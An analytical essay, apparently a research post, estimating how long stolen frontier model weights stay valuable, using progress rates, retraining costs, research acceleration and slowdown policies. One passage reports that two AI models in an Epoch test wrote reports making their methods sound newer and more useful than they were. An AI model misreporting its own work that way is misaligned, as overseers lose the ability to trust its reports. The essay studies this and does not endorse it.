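The straight line worked less well before that. GPT-4 took 18 months to fall seven points behind. Epoch AI's current estimate for models without reasoning training is six points a year, which gives 14 months. Its earlier estimate for the period before April 2024 was eight points a year, which gives ten and a half months. Both are too short because the averages include periods of faster progress. The six-point average includes faster progress after April 2024, and the eight-point average, which uses data from as far back as December 2021, includes faster progress before GPT-4's release.

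If the pace changes partway through, the calculation adds up the points gained at each pace. Suppose everyone slows to half pace three months after the theft. The frontier gains 3.5 points before the slowdown and needs another six months to gain the next 3.5, so the model stays near it for nine months. The followers also gain 3.5 points before the slowdown and then need a year for the remaining seven, so the thief stays ahead of them for 15 months. The old pace alone would give six and nine months, and the new pace alone would give 12 and 18.

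An early sign that the pace of progress has changed may be noise, so it is a weak reason to put a new value of *g* into the formula. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a change, using invented data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a moderate amount of noise, detection took two or three months. But when they ran the method on data with no change, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They tested only speed-ups, though there is no obvious reason why a slowdown would be easier to detect. An analyst who halved *g* after detecting an apparent slowdown would double the estimated life of a stolen model, possibly in error.

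### What a point means

The index has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues' method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The curves would fit the data equally well if the same number were added to every capability and difficulty, or if the whole scale were stretched. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

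The scale's arbitrary units don't affect the calculated times. If Epoch doubled every number on the scale, *D*, *G*, *g* and *f* would all double and the times would stay the same. But the times can be wrong if a point represents a larger difference in capability in one part of the scale than in another, or if someone combines numbers from different editions of the index.

An index can flatten because its tests have become too easy. A model that already scores 98 percent on most of them can improve a great deal while its score barely rises. If that lowered the measured *g* to seven points a year while progress continued as fast as before, *D* / *g* would give 12 months for a model that lasts six. Epoch reduces this risk by adding harder benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Progress could continue in a skill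 the index hardly covers, and for a thief who needs that skill, the model would fall behind sooner than the formula predicts.

Revisions to the data can also move a model across a threshold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the data that Epoch AI used in May 2026 and 7.1 points behind in the September data, although neither model had changed. With a tolerance of seven points, a stolen copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro would count as near the frontier in the May data but not in the September data.

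Converting a lag in months into a gap in points also introduces error. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and an average gap of about seven points. A frontier that gained seven points in three months would gain 28 in a year, twice the measured pace. The mismatch comes mainly from Epoch's lenient test for catching up.

A direct measurement of the gap is better to use when one is available. The eight-point gap that Epoch measured in early 2026 gives a lead of about seven months, whereas Epoch's four-month lag converts to a gap of only 4.7 points. The example's 10.5 points are based on CAISI's lag and an early theft, so they apply to a thief in a better position than average.

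### Jumps and early arrivals

The frontier moves in steps because it rises only when a developer finishes a better model. On 11 September 2024, GPT-4 was less than four points behind the best released model. The next day, OpenAI released o1-mini, which left GPT-4 more than ten points behind. A stolen GPT-4 would therefore have stopped being near the frontier on 12 September, whether its holder accepted a gap of five, seven or ten points.

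Claude Fable 5.2 was a smaller jump. It scored 174, while Epoch's trend, calculated before its release, put the frontier at 168.0 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1. The gap of about six points from the central estimate is five months of progress at the usual pace. A stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader with 169, would have fallen five points behind the frontier in one day, out of the seven points tolerated.

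Open-weight models also improve in jumps, so a lead can end sooner or later than the average rate of progress suggests. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview was 6.8 points above Llama 3.1, a lead that would last a thief about six months at 14 points a year. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview after just over four months, raising the best open-weight score by 6.6 points in less than a month. OpenAI's o3 was 7.3 points above R1 when it came out in April 2025, which again suggests about six months, but no open-weight model in Epoch's data passed it until January 2026, more than nine months later.

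A slowdown would probably make it harder to predict how long a stolen model stays valuable. Zhang and colleagues model a developer that waits until its next version is enough of an improvement to justify the cost of a release. Under that assumption, slower progress would mean longer waits between releases, so an estimate of a stolen model's life that is off by one release would be off by more months. For a decision that depends on the length of the lead, a range of several months on either side reflects this uncertainty better than a single date.

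### When the followers' pace depends on the frontier's

The table of four cases treats *g* and *f* as separate numbers, but followers who learn from the leaders' models may slow when the leaders do. Suppose a share *w* of the followers' 14 points a year depends on the frontier's progress, and the rest comes from their own research. When the frontier slows to half pace, the part that depends on it halves too:

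*f* = 14 × (1 − *w* / 2)

If *w* is zero, the followers keep their pace and the thief's lead lasts nine months. If half their progress depends on the frontier, *f* falls to 10.5 and the lead lasts 12 months. If all of it does, *f* falls to seven and the lead lasts 18 months. When the slowdown starts only at the frontier, treating the two paces as independent underestimates the lead by up to nine months.

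The formula also assumes that followers slow immediately, which is unlikely if they are still learning from models already on sale. With *w* at 1, followers who kept improving at 14 points a year for six months would gain seven points, leaving 3.5 to gain at half that pace. The thief's lead would then last 12 months instead of 18. If they kept that initial pace for nine months, they would match the stolen model before they slowed, and the thief would gain nothing from the slowdown.

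## Allowing for further training and the cost of running the model

The two divisions hold only if a stolen model never changes. But a holder with chips and skilled staff can make it more capable by training it further, connecting it to tools or letting it reason for longer. All three cost money, and a thief who uses the model heavily may spend more on running it than they saved on training by stealing it.

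### How DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but hasn't learned to behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into the finished model that a developer sells or publishes. The Chinese company DeepSeek made two finished models from the same base, V3-Base, releasing V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they began by training V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked them, giving a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (It gave equal weight to whether the attempt followed the required format.) Training then made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

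*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format. If four are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. So the questions need to be hard for the model but not impossible.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added about 800,000 example answers and more reinforcement learning.

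| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |

The table probably understates what the new training added. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 had already learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series by distillation. The gain was smallest in software repair, where DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning because each attempt took a long time to test.

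The added training for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is about 5 percent of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3. This figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments on a smaller model, so developing R1 cost more, but somebody following the published method could skip much of that work. R1 raised the best open-weight score by 6.6 points, which is almost six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

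A holder can also get better answers without changing the weights. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent, at 16 times the running cost. It also helps to run the model inside a program that lets it search the web, or run code and read the result. A holder can connect an old model to tools that didn't exist when its developer trained it.

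### What the holder needs

A thief may not get the base model. The servers that run the model for customers hold the finished version, which is better on the day of the theft but has less room to improve with further training, because the developer has already applied the methods it knew.

Earlier post-training can also hinder further training. Guo and colleagues argue that training on human-written answers may stop a model from finding better ways to reason, since people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking. A version of V3-Base trained on a few thousand example answers scored only 59.0 percent on the AIME, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek recovered the loss with more reinforcement learning, and it went back to V3-Base for the large round of training on example answers. A thief with only the finished model can try more reinforcement learning but can't go back to the base model.

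Guo and colleagues name three requirements for this kind of training: hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. They used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and 512 Nvidia H800 chips for less than 12 days. A state laboratory could easily provide all of this. A criminal group might rent the chips, but it would also need people who can fix a training run that goes wrong.

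That expertise matters even when the method is public. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released model with 32 billion weights, reports that post-training took about nine days. The developers ran each stage several times because little theory exists to guide the choice of settings, and the best settings depend on the base model.

R1's low cost is also a poor guide to what a competitive post-training run costs now, because developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, which are practice tasks with a way to grade the result. A thief who takes only the weights would have to get these environments elsewhere or build them. Badly built environments can also do harm, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of AI misbehaviour.

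### When old weights keep up

Suppose the holder's improvements add *h* points a year to the stolen model. The frontier then pulls away at *g* − *h* instead of *g*, so

time near the frontier = *D* / (*g* − *h*)

Suppose also that half of the frontier's 14 points a year come from better pretraining, and half from post-training methods that developers publish at once and that work equally well on older weights. A holder who applies every new method gains seven points a year, so the gap grows by only seven points a year. If a model seven points behind still counts as near the frontier, this one stays near it for 12 months instead of six.

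| What slows to half pace | *g* | *h* | Months near the frontier, weights unchanged | Months near the frontier, weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Pretraining only | 10.5 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| Post-training only | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 7 | 3.5 | 12 | 24 |

If the holder keeps retraining the stolen model, a slowdown in pretraining alone extends the model's useful life as much as a slowdown in everything. A slowdown in post-training alone doesn't extend it, because the stolen model's yearly improvement falls by as much as the frontier's.

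The same subtraction applies to how long the stolen model stays ahead of free alternatives. New post-training methods improve both alike, so only better pretraining of the free models closes the gap. In the example, the lead grows from nine months to 18.

These figures are close to the best case for a holder. Developers keep many methods secret, and if the holder could copy only half of the progress in post-training, the 12 months in the first row would shrink to eight. Still, post-training can improve a model a lot. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, though their pretraining losses were almost the same. Somebody with GPT-4o's base weights and the methods behind o1 might have matched the best released model as late as March 2025, ten months after GPT-4o came out. But OpenAI didn't publish those methods, and nearly equal losses don't prove that the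 two models had the same base.

### Ord's case that a plateau makes theft less valuable

A pretraining plateau can keep stolen weights useful for longer and still make them less worth stealing. Ord made the second point in early 2025 with a scenario in which training compute stays at roughly GPT-4's level and developers gain new capability by using 100 times as much computation on each answer. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord thought was falling about fourfold a year as methods improved and chips got cheaper. The thief would still have to pay for the extra computation on every question.

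The fourfold figure looks reasonable for GPT-4. RAND put the cost of training it at $78 million. At Ord's rate, that would fall to about $7 million in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, which it built to rival models such as GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because V3 was the better model and the $5.6 million doesn't include the research behind it.

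To compare the two ways of spending computation, Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 100 times as much inference is an increase of two orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. This counts as 1.4 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so the model performs as if its developer had used about 25 times as much computation in pretraining. Somebody who steals the weights gets the original model, but has to pay for the extra inference each time they want the improved performance.

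The factor of 0.7 is a rough middle value, since the estimates in the studies Ord cites range from 0.5 to 1. Extra reasoning helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming. With many methods, the gains eventually stop, even if the user buys more computation.

### What it would cost to train the model again

The saving from a theft shrinks each year because somebody else could train an equally good model for less. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a model costs $500 million to train today, then after *t* years the replacement cost is

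$500 million / 6^*t*

That is about $83 million after one year and $14 million after two.

Suppose methods improve at half that pace, so that two years of progress achieve what one year did before. Because the gains multiply, the yearly factor is the square root of six, about 2.45, rather than three. The replacement cost then falls to about $204 million after one year and $83 million after two.

| Yearly fall in the cost of training an equal model | After one year | After two years |
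|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2.45-fold (half pace) | $204 million | $83 million |
| Fourfold (Ord) | $125 million | $31 million |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | $83 million | $14 million |
| Ninefold (their other measure) | $56 million | $6 million |
| Fiftyfold (the top of their range) | $10 million | $0.2 million |

Banerjee imagined a government paying $100 million for a frontier model's weights. At the sixfold rate, training an equal model would cost less than that after 11 months, and at half pace, after almost 22 months. By this measure, slower progress in training methods therefore keeps stolen weights valuable for longer. A slowdown in which developers buy fewer chips would not, as long as methods kept improving at the old rate.

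The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because they had to infer the effect of extra computation from three families of Meta's Llama models. Their estimate also covers only the amount of computation. If chips also get 30 percent cheaper each year, the replacement cost after one year is about $58 million instead of $83 million. But salaries and data may not get cheaper. If they made up $100 million of the original $500 million, and only the other $400 million fell sixfold, the replacement would cost $167 million after a year.

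Replacement cost is also only an upper limit on what the weights are worth to somebody who could train the model themselves and has time to wait. Once an equally good open-weight model is available, the replacement is free.

### Ten thousand questions or ten billion

How much running costs reduce the value of a theft depends on how many questions the thief wants to ask. Leaving out post-training and constant factors, Ord writes the computation used over a model's life as

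*C* ≈ *N* × *D* + *d* × *N* × *I*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* here is the number of tokens in the training data, *d* is the number of questions, and *I* is the number of tokens in each answer. A thief avoids the training computation in the first term but still needs the computation for running the model in the second. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. At those figures, running the model has used as much computation as training it after ten billion answers. If each answer is 100 times as long, this happens after 100 million answers.

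Ord's argument is strong for a thief who wants to sell access, because a company with millions of customers could reach 100 million answers within weeks. But it is weak for the kind of thief Nevo worries about, since a group that needs 10,000 long answers to plan one attack would generate a billion tokens, one ten-thousandth of the number in the training data.

Two mathematical results from 2026 show how wide the range is. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down under a smooth external force. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 410,000 a second. An outside estimate puts the cost to a customer at several million to about ten million dollars, and OpenAI's own computing cost at around $1 million.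 A thief with the same weights and a single server could not have repeated this work in a useful amount of time.

Anthropic's model needed far less for its August result on the Riemann zeta function, which raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about 42 percent to more than 66 percent. It used about sixty subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens, that output would cost about $465. Even if the unreleased model cost ten times as much to run, the total would be about $4,650, which a thief could easily afford.

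A stolen model also becomes expensive to run compared with newer models that are equally good. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given benchmark score about threefold a year. Much of that comes from new models that need less computation, so somebody who keeps running the old weights gets little of it. They still benefit from falling hardware prices, which the researchers estimate drop 30 percent a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10 on the stolen model still costs $7 a year later, when a newer model may do it for $1 or $2. The difference is probably largest for the best models, since prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

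Recent chips may help the holder of a stolen model more than that 30 percent suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A thief who can't buy the newest chips would miss most of this gain.

### Where the extra computation goes

Ord also considered the possibility that developers use the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, keep its best answers, and train a new model to give such answers directly. The improvement is then in the weights, so anyone who steals them gets it without repeating the extra inference.

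His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It used a long search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process over 4.9 million games against itself. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human. A thief who took the network but couldn't afford to run the search would therefore have had a strong player, but one much weaker than DeepMind's.

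For the first reasoning models, the evidence favours Ord's original scenario. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the newer model scored 34 points higher, but only six points higher when he compared answers of equal length. The other 28 points, or 82 percent of the gain, came with reasoning up to 30 times as long. The corresponding share was 63 percent on GPQA Diamond and 92 percent on a mock AIME.

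That 82 percent of the gain still depends partly on the weights, because reinforcement learning taught the newer model to make good use of such long reasoning, which the older model hadn't learned to do. A thief who takes Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets that skill but has to pay for the tokens. Buying more tokens for the older model wouldn't produce the same result.

Longer answers can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost of the model with the cost of a person doing the same work. If a model does a one-hour job for $1 and a ten-hour job for $10, the longer job takes ten times as much computation but is no more expensive relative to a person. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was like this. Its charts use invented data, so this is informed judgement, but it fits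 Gundlach and colleagues' finding that holding cost constant removed about half of the progress on science questions and much less of it in software and mathematics.

By 2026, the original scenario fits less well. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, expected progress from scaling up training to slow, with more of the remaining gains coming from inference. Instead, OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly again in 2026, and the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 20 points in a year. Developers also use more of the results of inference to train their models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining once took 90 to 99 percent of training computation, whereas developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning. For R1, an early example, DeepSeek had a partly trained version write many solutions, kept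 about 600,000 correct or approved ones, and trained V3-Base on them.

The newest models therefore combine both scenarios, with more of the capability in the weights than Ord's argument about theft assumed. Long reasoning and large teams of agents still make heavy use expensive, which is a real obstacle to competing with OpenAI for customers, but someone who wants a few thousand good answers can get most of the benefit from the weights and a modest number of chips.

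## Allowing for a stolen model that does AI research

A thief with an AI laboratory can use a stolen model to help build better ones. The thief can then keep benefiting from the stolen model after other models have surpassed it. It may even be worth most once it is out of date, because the successors it helped to build won't be finished until then.

The two divisions need one more number to cover this case. Let *u* be how many times faster the thief's research goes with the stolen model than with the models it would otherwise have used. Without the theft, the thief's laboratory starts *G* points below the stolen model, gains *f* points a year and matches it after *G* / *f* years. With the theft, it gains *u* × *f* points a year, so on that same date its own newest model is better than the stolen one by

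head start = (*u* − 1) × *G*

In the earlier example, *G* was 10.5 points and *f* was 14 points a year. Suppose the stolen model makes research 1.5 times as fast. After nine months, when the laboratory would otherwise have just matched the stolen model, its own model is 5.25 points better. That is four and a half months of progress at its normal pace, and the laboratory keeps that gain even if it deletes the stolen model.

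If everyone slows to half pace on the day of the theft, the head start is still 5.25 points, because the formula no longer includes *f*. But it takes 18 months to build up, and at the new pace it equals nine months of progress instead of four and a half. Slower progress therefore also makes this kind of value last longer, measured in months.

The formula assumes that *u* stays constant. This overstates *u* at first, since the thief needs time to get the model running, and may understate it later, when the thief's own new models speed up research further.

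### Seventeen months or five

The forum writer tlevin worked through a hypothetical case in which a theft like this leaves the victim no time to be careful. Developer X, a company or a country, has a model called Agent-GPT-7 that can do 90 percent of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs about four months to train a much better model using Agent-GPT-7, and another four months to train a roughly superintelligent one using that better model. Rival Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step takes Y 20 months. Without X's weights, Y would first need about 18 months to build a model as good as Agent-GPT-7, with an 80 percent range of 12 to 24 months.

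On these central estimates, X needs eight months, while Y needs 40 with the stolen weights and 58 without them, so X has little to fear. But neither side knows the numbers well, and X thinks Y could take anywhere from five to 80 months with the weights. Both sides also fear that whoever gets superintelligence first could take over the other, so X has to plan for the possibility that Y will be fast.

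Without the theft, X needs to plan for Y finishing in as little as 12 + 5 = 17 months. X can therefore spend nine of those months on safety tests, talks with Y or waiting periods before it uses each new model for research. With the theft, Y might finish in five months, and X could lose even if it skipped every precaution. Neither side can check the other's promise to slow down, so both have a reason to rush.

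The five months look too short on tlevin's own assumptions, because they are the low end of X's range for one step and Y has two steps to complete. At five months per step, Y would need 10 months with the weights and 22 without. X would still lose 12 months to the theft, but could finish just ahead of Y.

The table keeps tlevin's figures and shows what happens when progress is slower.

| Months | As posted | Every step twice as slow | Only the two research steps twice as slow |
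|---|---|---|---|
| X at full speed | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Fastest Y without the weights | 17 | 34 | 22 |
| Fastest Y with the weights | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Time the theft takes from X | 12 | 24 | 12 |

If every step takes twice as long, X loses two years to the theft instead of one. X can still spend slightly more than half its time on caution without the theft, and none with it. But some precautions take a fixed time, so a slowdown can make them possible. For example, X and Y could negotiate a treaty that takes nine months if the slowdown gave them ten months to deal with the theft instead of five.

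In the last column, Y catches up no more slowly than before, perhaps because it is following a route that X has already shown to work. Y then gains the same 12 months from the theft as before. This agrees with *G* / *f*, where the time a thief gains depends on how soon it could have had an equal model anyway.

An 18-month catch-up time for Y fits only a model that X keeps to itself, because it is more than twice the longest lag that outside testers measured in 2026. If Y needed eight months, with a low end of about five, the theft would cut X's time from ten months to five. Free models could also overtake Y's successors. If free models matched X's next model eight months after X trained it, they would arrive in month 12, when Y would still be eight months from finishing its own.

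### Chips, weights and the temptation to race

tlevin's main critic in the same discussion expected computing power to matter more than weights or algorithms, though with a lot of uncertainty. A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows how much depends on this. It makes progress in AI software proportional to

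labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Suppose Y has as much labour as X but a fifth of the chips for experiments. Its research then goes at 0.2^0.45, or about half, of X's pace, and a four-month step takes Y about eight months. But AI labour runs on chips too. If Y can also run only a fifth as many copies of the model, its pace falls to a fifth of X's and the step takes 20 months, as tlevin assumed. A shortage of chips therefore slows a thief a great deal, and the critic is right about that. It doesn't make the theft worthless, because the weights still spare Y the time it would have needed to build them.

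The critic also argued that secure weights could make a race worse. Suppose two rivals are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Each will invest more to be safe, notice the other doing the same, and invest more again. If they could see each other's models, as rivals can count each other's nuclear weapons, they might stop. A developer would also gain less from racing ahead if its rivals could catch up almost immediately. The critic tentatively concluded that major nations should have access to competing models.

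One reply was that X could let Y query its model without handing over the weights. The critic answered that Y couldn't be sure it was querying X's best model, or that X hadn't deliberately weakened it.

tlevin's reply was that the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country more warheads, but a rival who has the weights has the model. Warheads are also little help in making more warheads, and beyond several thousand, more of them add almost nothing, whereas an AI model can help to build its successor. The critic accepted that it is "very scary" if more of the world's computing power can use the best system for AI research.

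Another participant doubted that weak security would discourage anyone from developing such a model. In their example, a company with poor security builds a model for commercial reasons that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company but has to race to stay ahead of China. Good security from the start would have given the US a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position.

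The replies are more convincing on theft, because a thief gets the model's abilities as well as the information. The critic's point about mutual fear is still a good argument for inspections, which could give rivals the information without the abilities.

### The theft of Agent-2

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a theft like this in *AI 2027*, a scenario that was their best guess at the future when they published it that April. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, and stealing the weights would speed up China's research by nearly as much.

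Chinese intelligence thinks it may get only one chance to steal a model, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. It therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model. (Outside the story, Banerjee also says a thief may get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many.) Slower progress would be a reason to steal sooner, because the model would improve less with each month of waiting while the developer kept improving its security.

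In the story, China waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Russia also tries and fails. Its spies do steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are little use to a country without a notable AI project.

OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March, so the stolen model, Agent-2, is the most advanced in the world for about a month. By August, DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further, but it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace. *AI 2027* attributes this mainly to a shortage of computing power, since DeepCent has about 10 percent of the world's supply and OpenBrain has 20 percent. AI makes DeepCent's algorithmic research ten times as fast, and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. From then on, the Chinese have to train their own models.

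Whether the theft helped DeepCent catch up depends on whether one measures the gap in calendar time or in the amount of research. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and in August 2027 it is two months behind. But in 2026 OpenBrain's AIs make its research about 1.5 times as fast, so six months of its work equal about nine months of unaided research. In the summer of 2027 they make it 10 to 25 times as fast, so two months of its work equal 20 to 50 months of unaided research, at least twice the earlier gap.

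The story shows how a stolen research model could lose its direct value within months while the thief stayed closer to the leader than before. It isn't evidence that a theft would go this way, and its authors thought events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster.

### What current models add to research

How much a theft would help a laboratory today depends on *u*, and the evidence about *u* seems to conflict. AI models do badly when they carry out a research project alone, but they seem to have sped up progress a good deal at Anthropic, where they work alongside researchers.

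In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

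On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

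This evidence comes from a small number of attempts at one problem, but two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion. According to the article, agents have mostly made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify.

The evidence from Anthropic is about AI working with people. The company's pace has roughly doubled, and METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They judged this to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

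The estimate could be far off. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Tadepalli also thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, and once he allows for that, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but chips for experiments are a separate input. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, so outsiders can't settle the question.

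Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of overall AI progress. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If AI improves only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast, and she allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. New discoveries also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

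This calculation suggests that a thief's progress would be limited by chips, because even making researchers ten times faster may only double a laboratory's overall progress. The thief would also need researchers good enough to choose the questions and catch inflated results. A criminal gang would get almost none of this research value from the weights.

The head-start formula gives a rough figure for a state laboratory. Suppose the laboratory has enough chips, and its own models are six months behind the one it steals. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. Suppose the laboratory's own models speed up its progress by the same factor. If the stolen model makes progress 1.7 times as fast, *u* is 1.7 / 1.2, or about 1.4. The head start is then 0.4 × 6 months, or about two and a half months. If Tadepalli is right,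 it is about one month.

The head start would grow quickly with better models. Suppose a laboratory's own models made its progress 1.7 times as fast, and it stole a model like Banerjee's imaginary GPT-8, which would raise that to five times. With the same six-month lag, the head start would be almost a year. Lifland and colleagues warn that if companies soon train an AI that can replace their human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

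## Judging what a deliberate slowdown does

Most plans to slow AI down would slow only some developers. When Anthropic delays a training run, it slows one company at the frontier, so older models stay close to the best for a little longer. American chip controls slow the Chinese companies that publish free models, so a stolen model stays ahead of those models for longer. An agreement that slowed everyone could have both effects, as in the earlier table of four cases. None of these measures directly changes how long a stolen model can do one fixed task.

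| Measure | Who slows down | More time near the frontier? | More time ahead of free models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts a pretraining run six weeks late | One leader | Six weeks at most | Hardly any |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research | Leaders | About a month | Only if their release waits too |
| Developers keep finished models off the market | Followers who distil them | No | Yes |
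| The US restricts Chinese use of chips abroad | Chinese followers | No | Yes |
| A treaty freezes every developer at its current level | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| A treaty sets one ceiling for all developers | Leaders first | Yes | No |

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a paragraph in which he says the delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from model development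 to alignment projects.

Because the delay comes before training, Anthropic gets six weeks to improve its defences without new weights to protect. A delay between training and release gives thieves more time to steal a model that is better than anything on sale, because the finished weights are already on the company's servers.

News reports have confused the training delay with a release delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a postponed release. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This release pause may help a thief more than the training delay, since followers can't query the unreleased models to distil them.

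The training delay could keep Anthropic's existing models unbeaten for up to six more weeks, equivalent to about 1.6 points of progress at 14 points a year. But OpenAI or Google may release a better model in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

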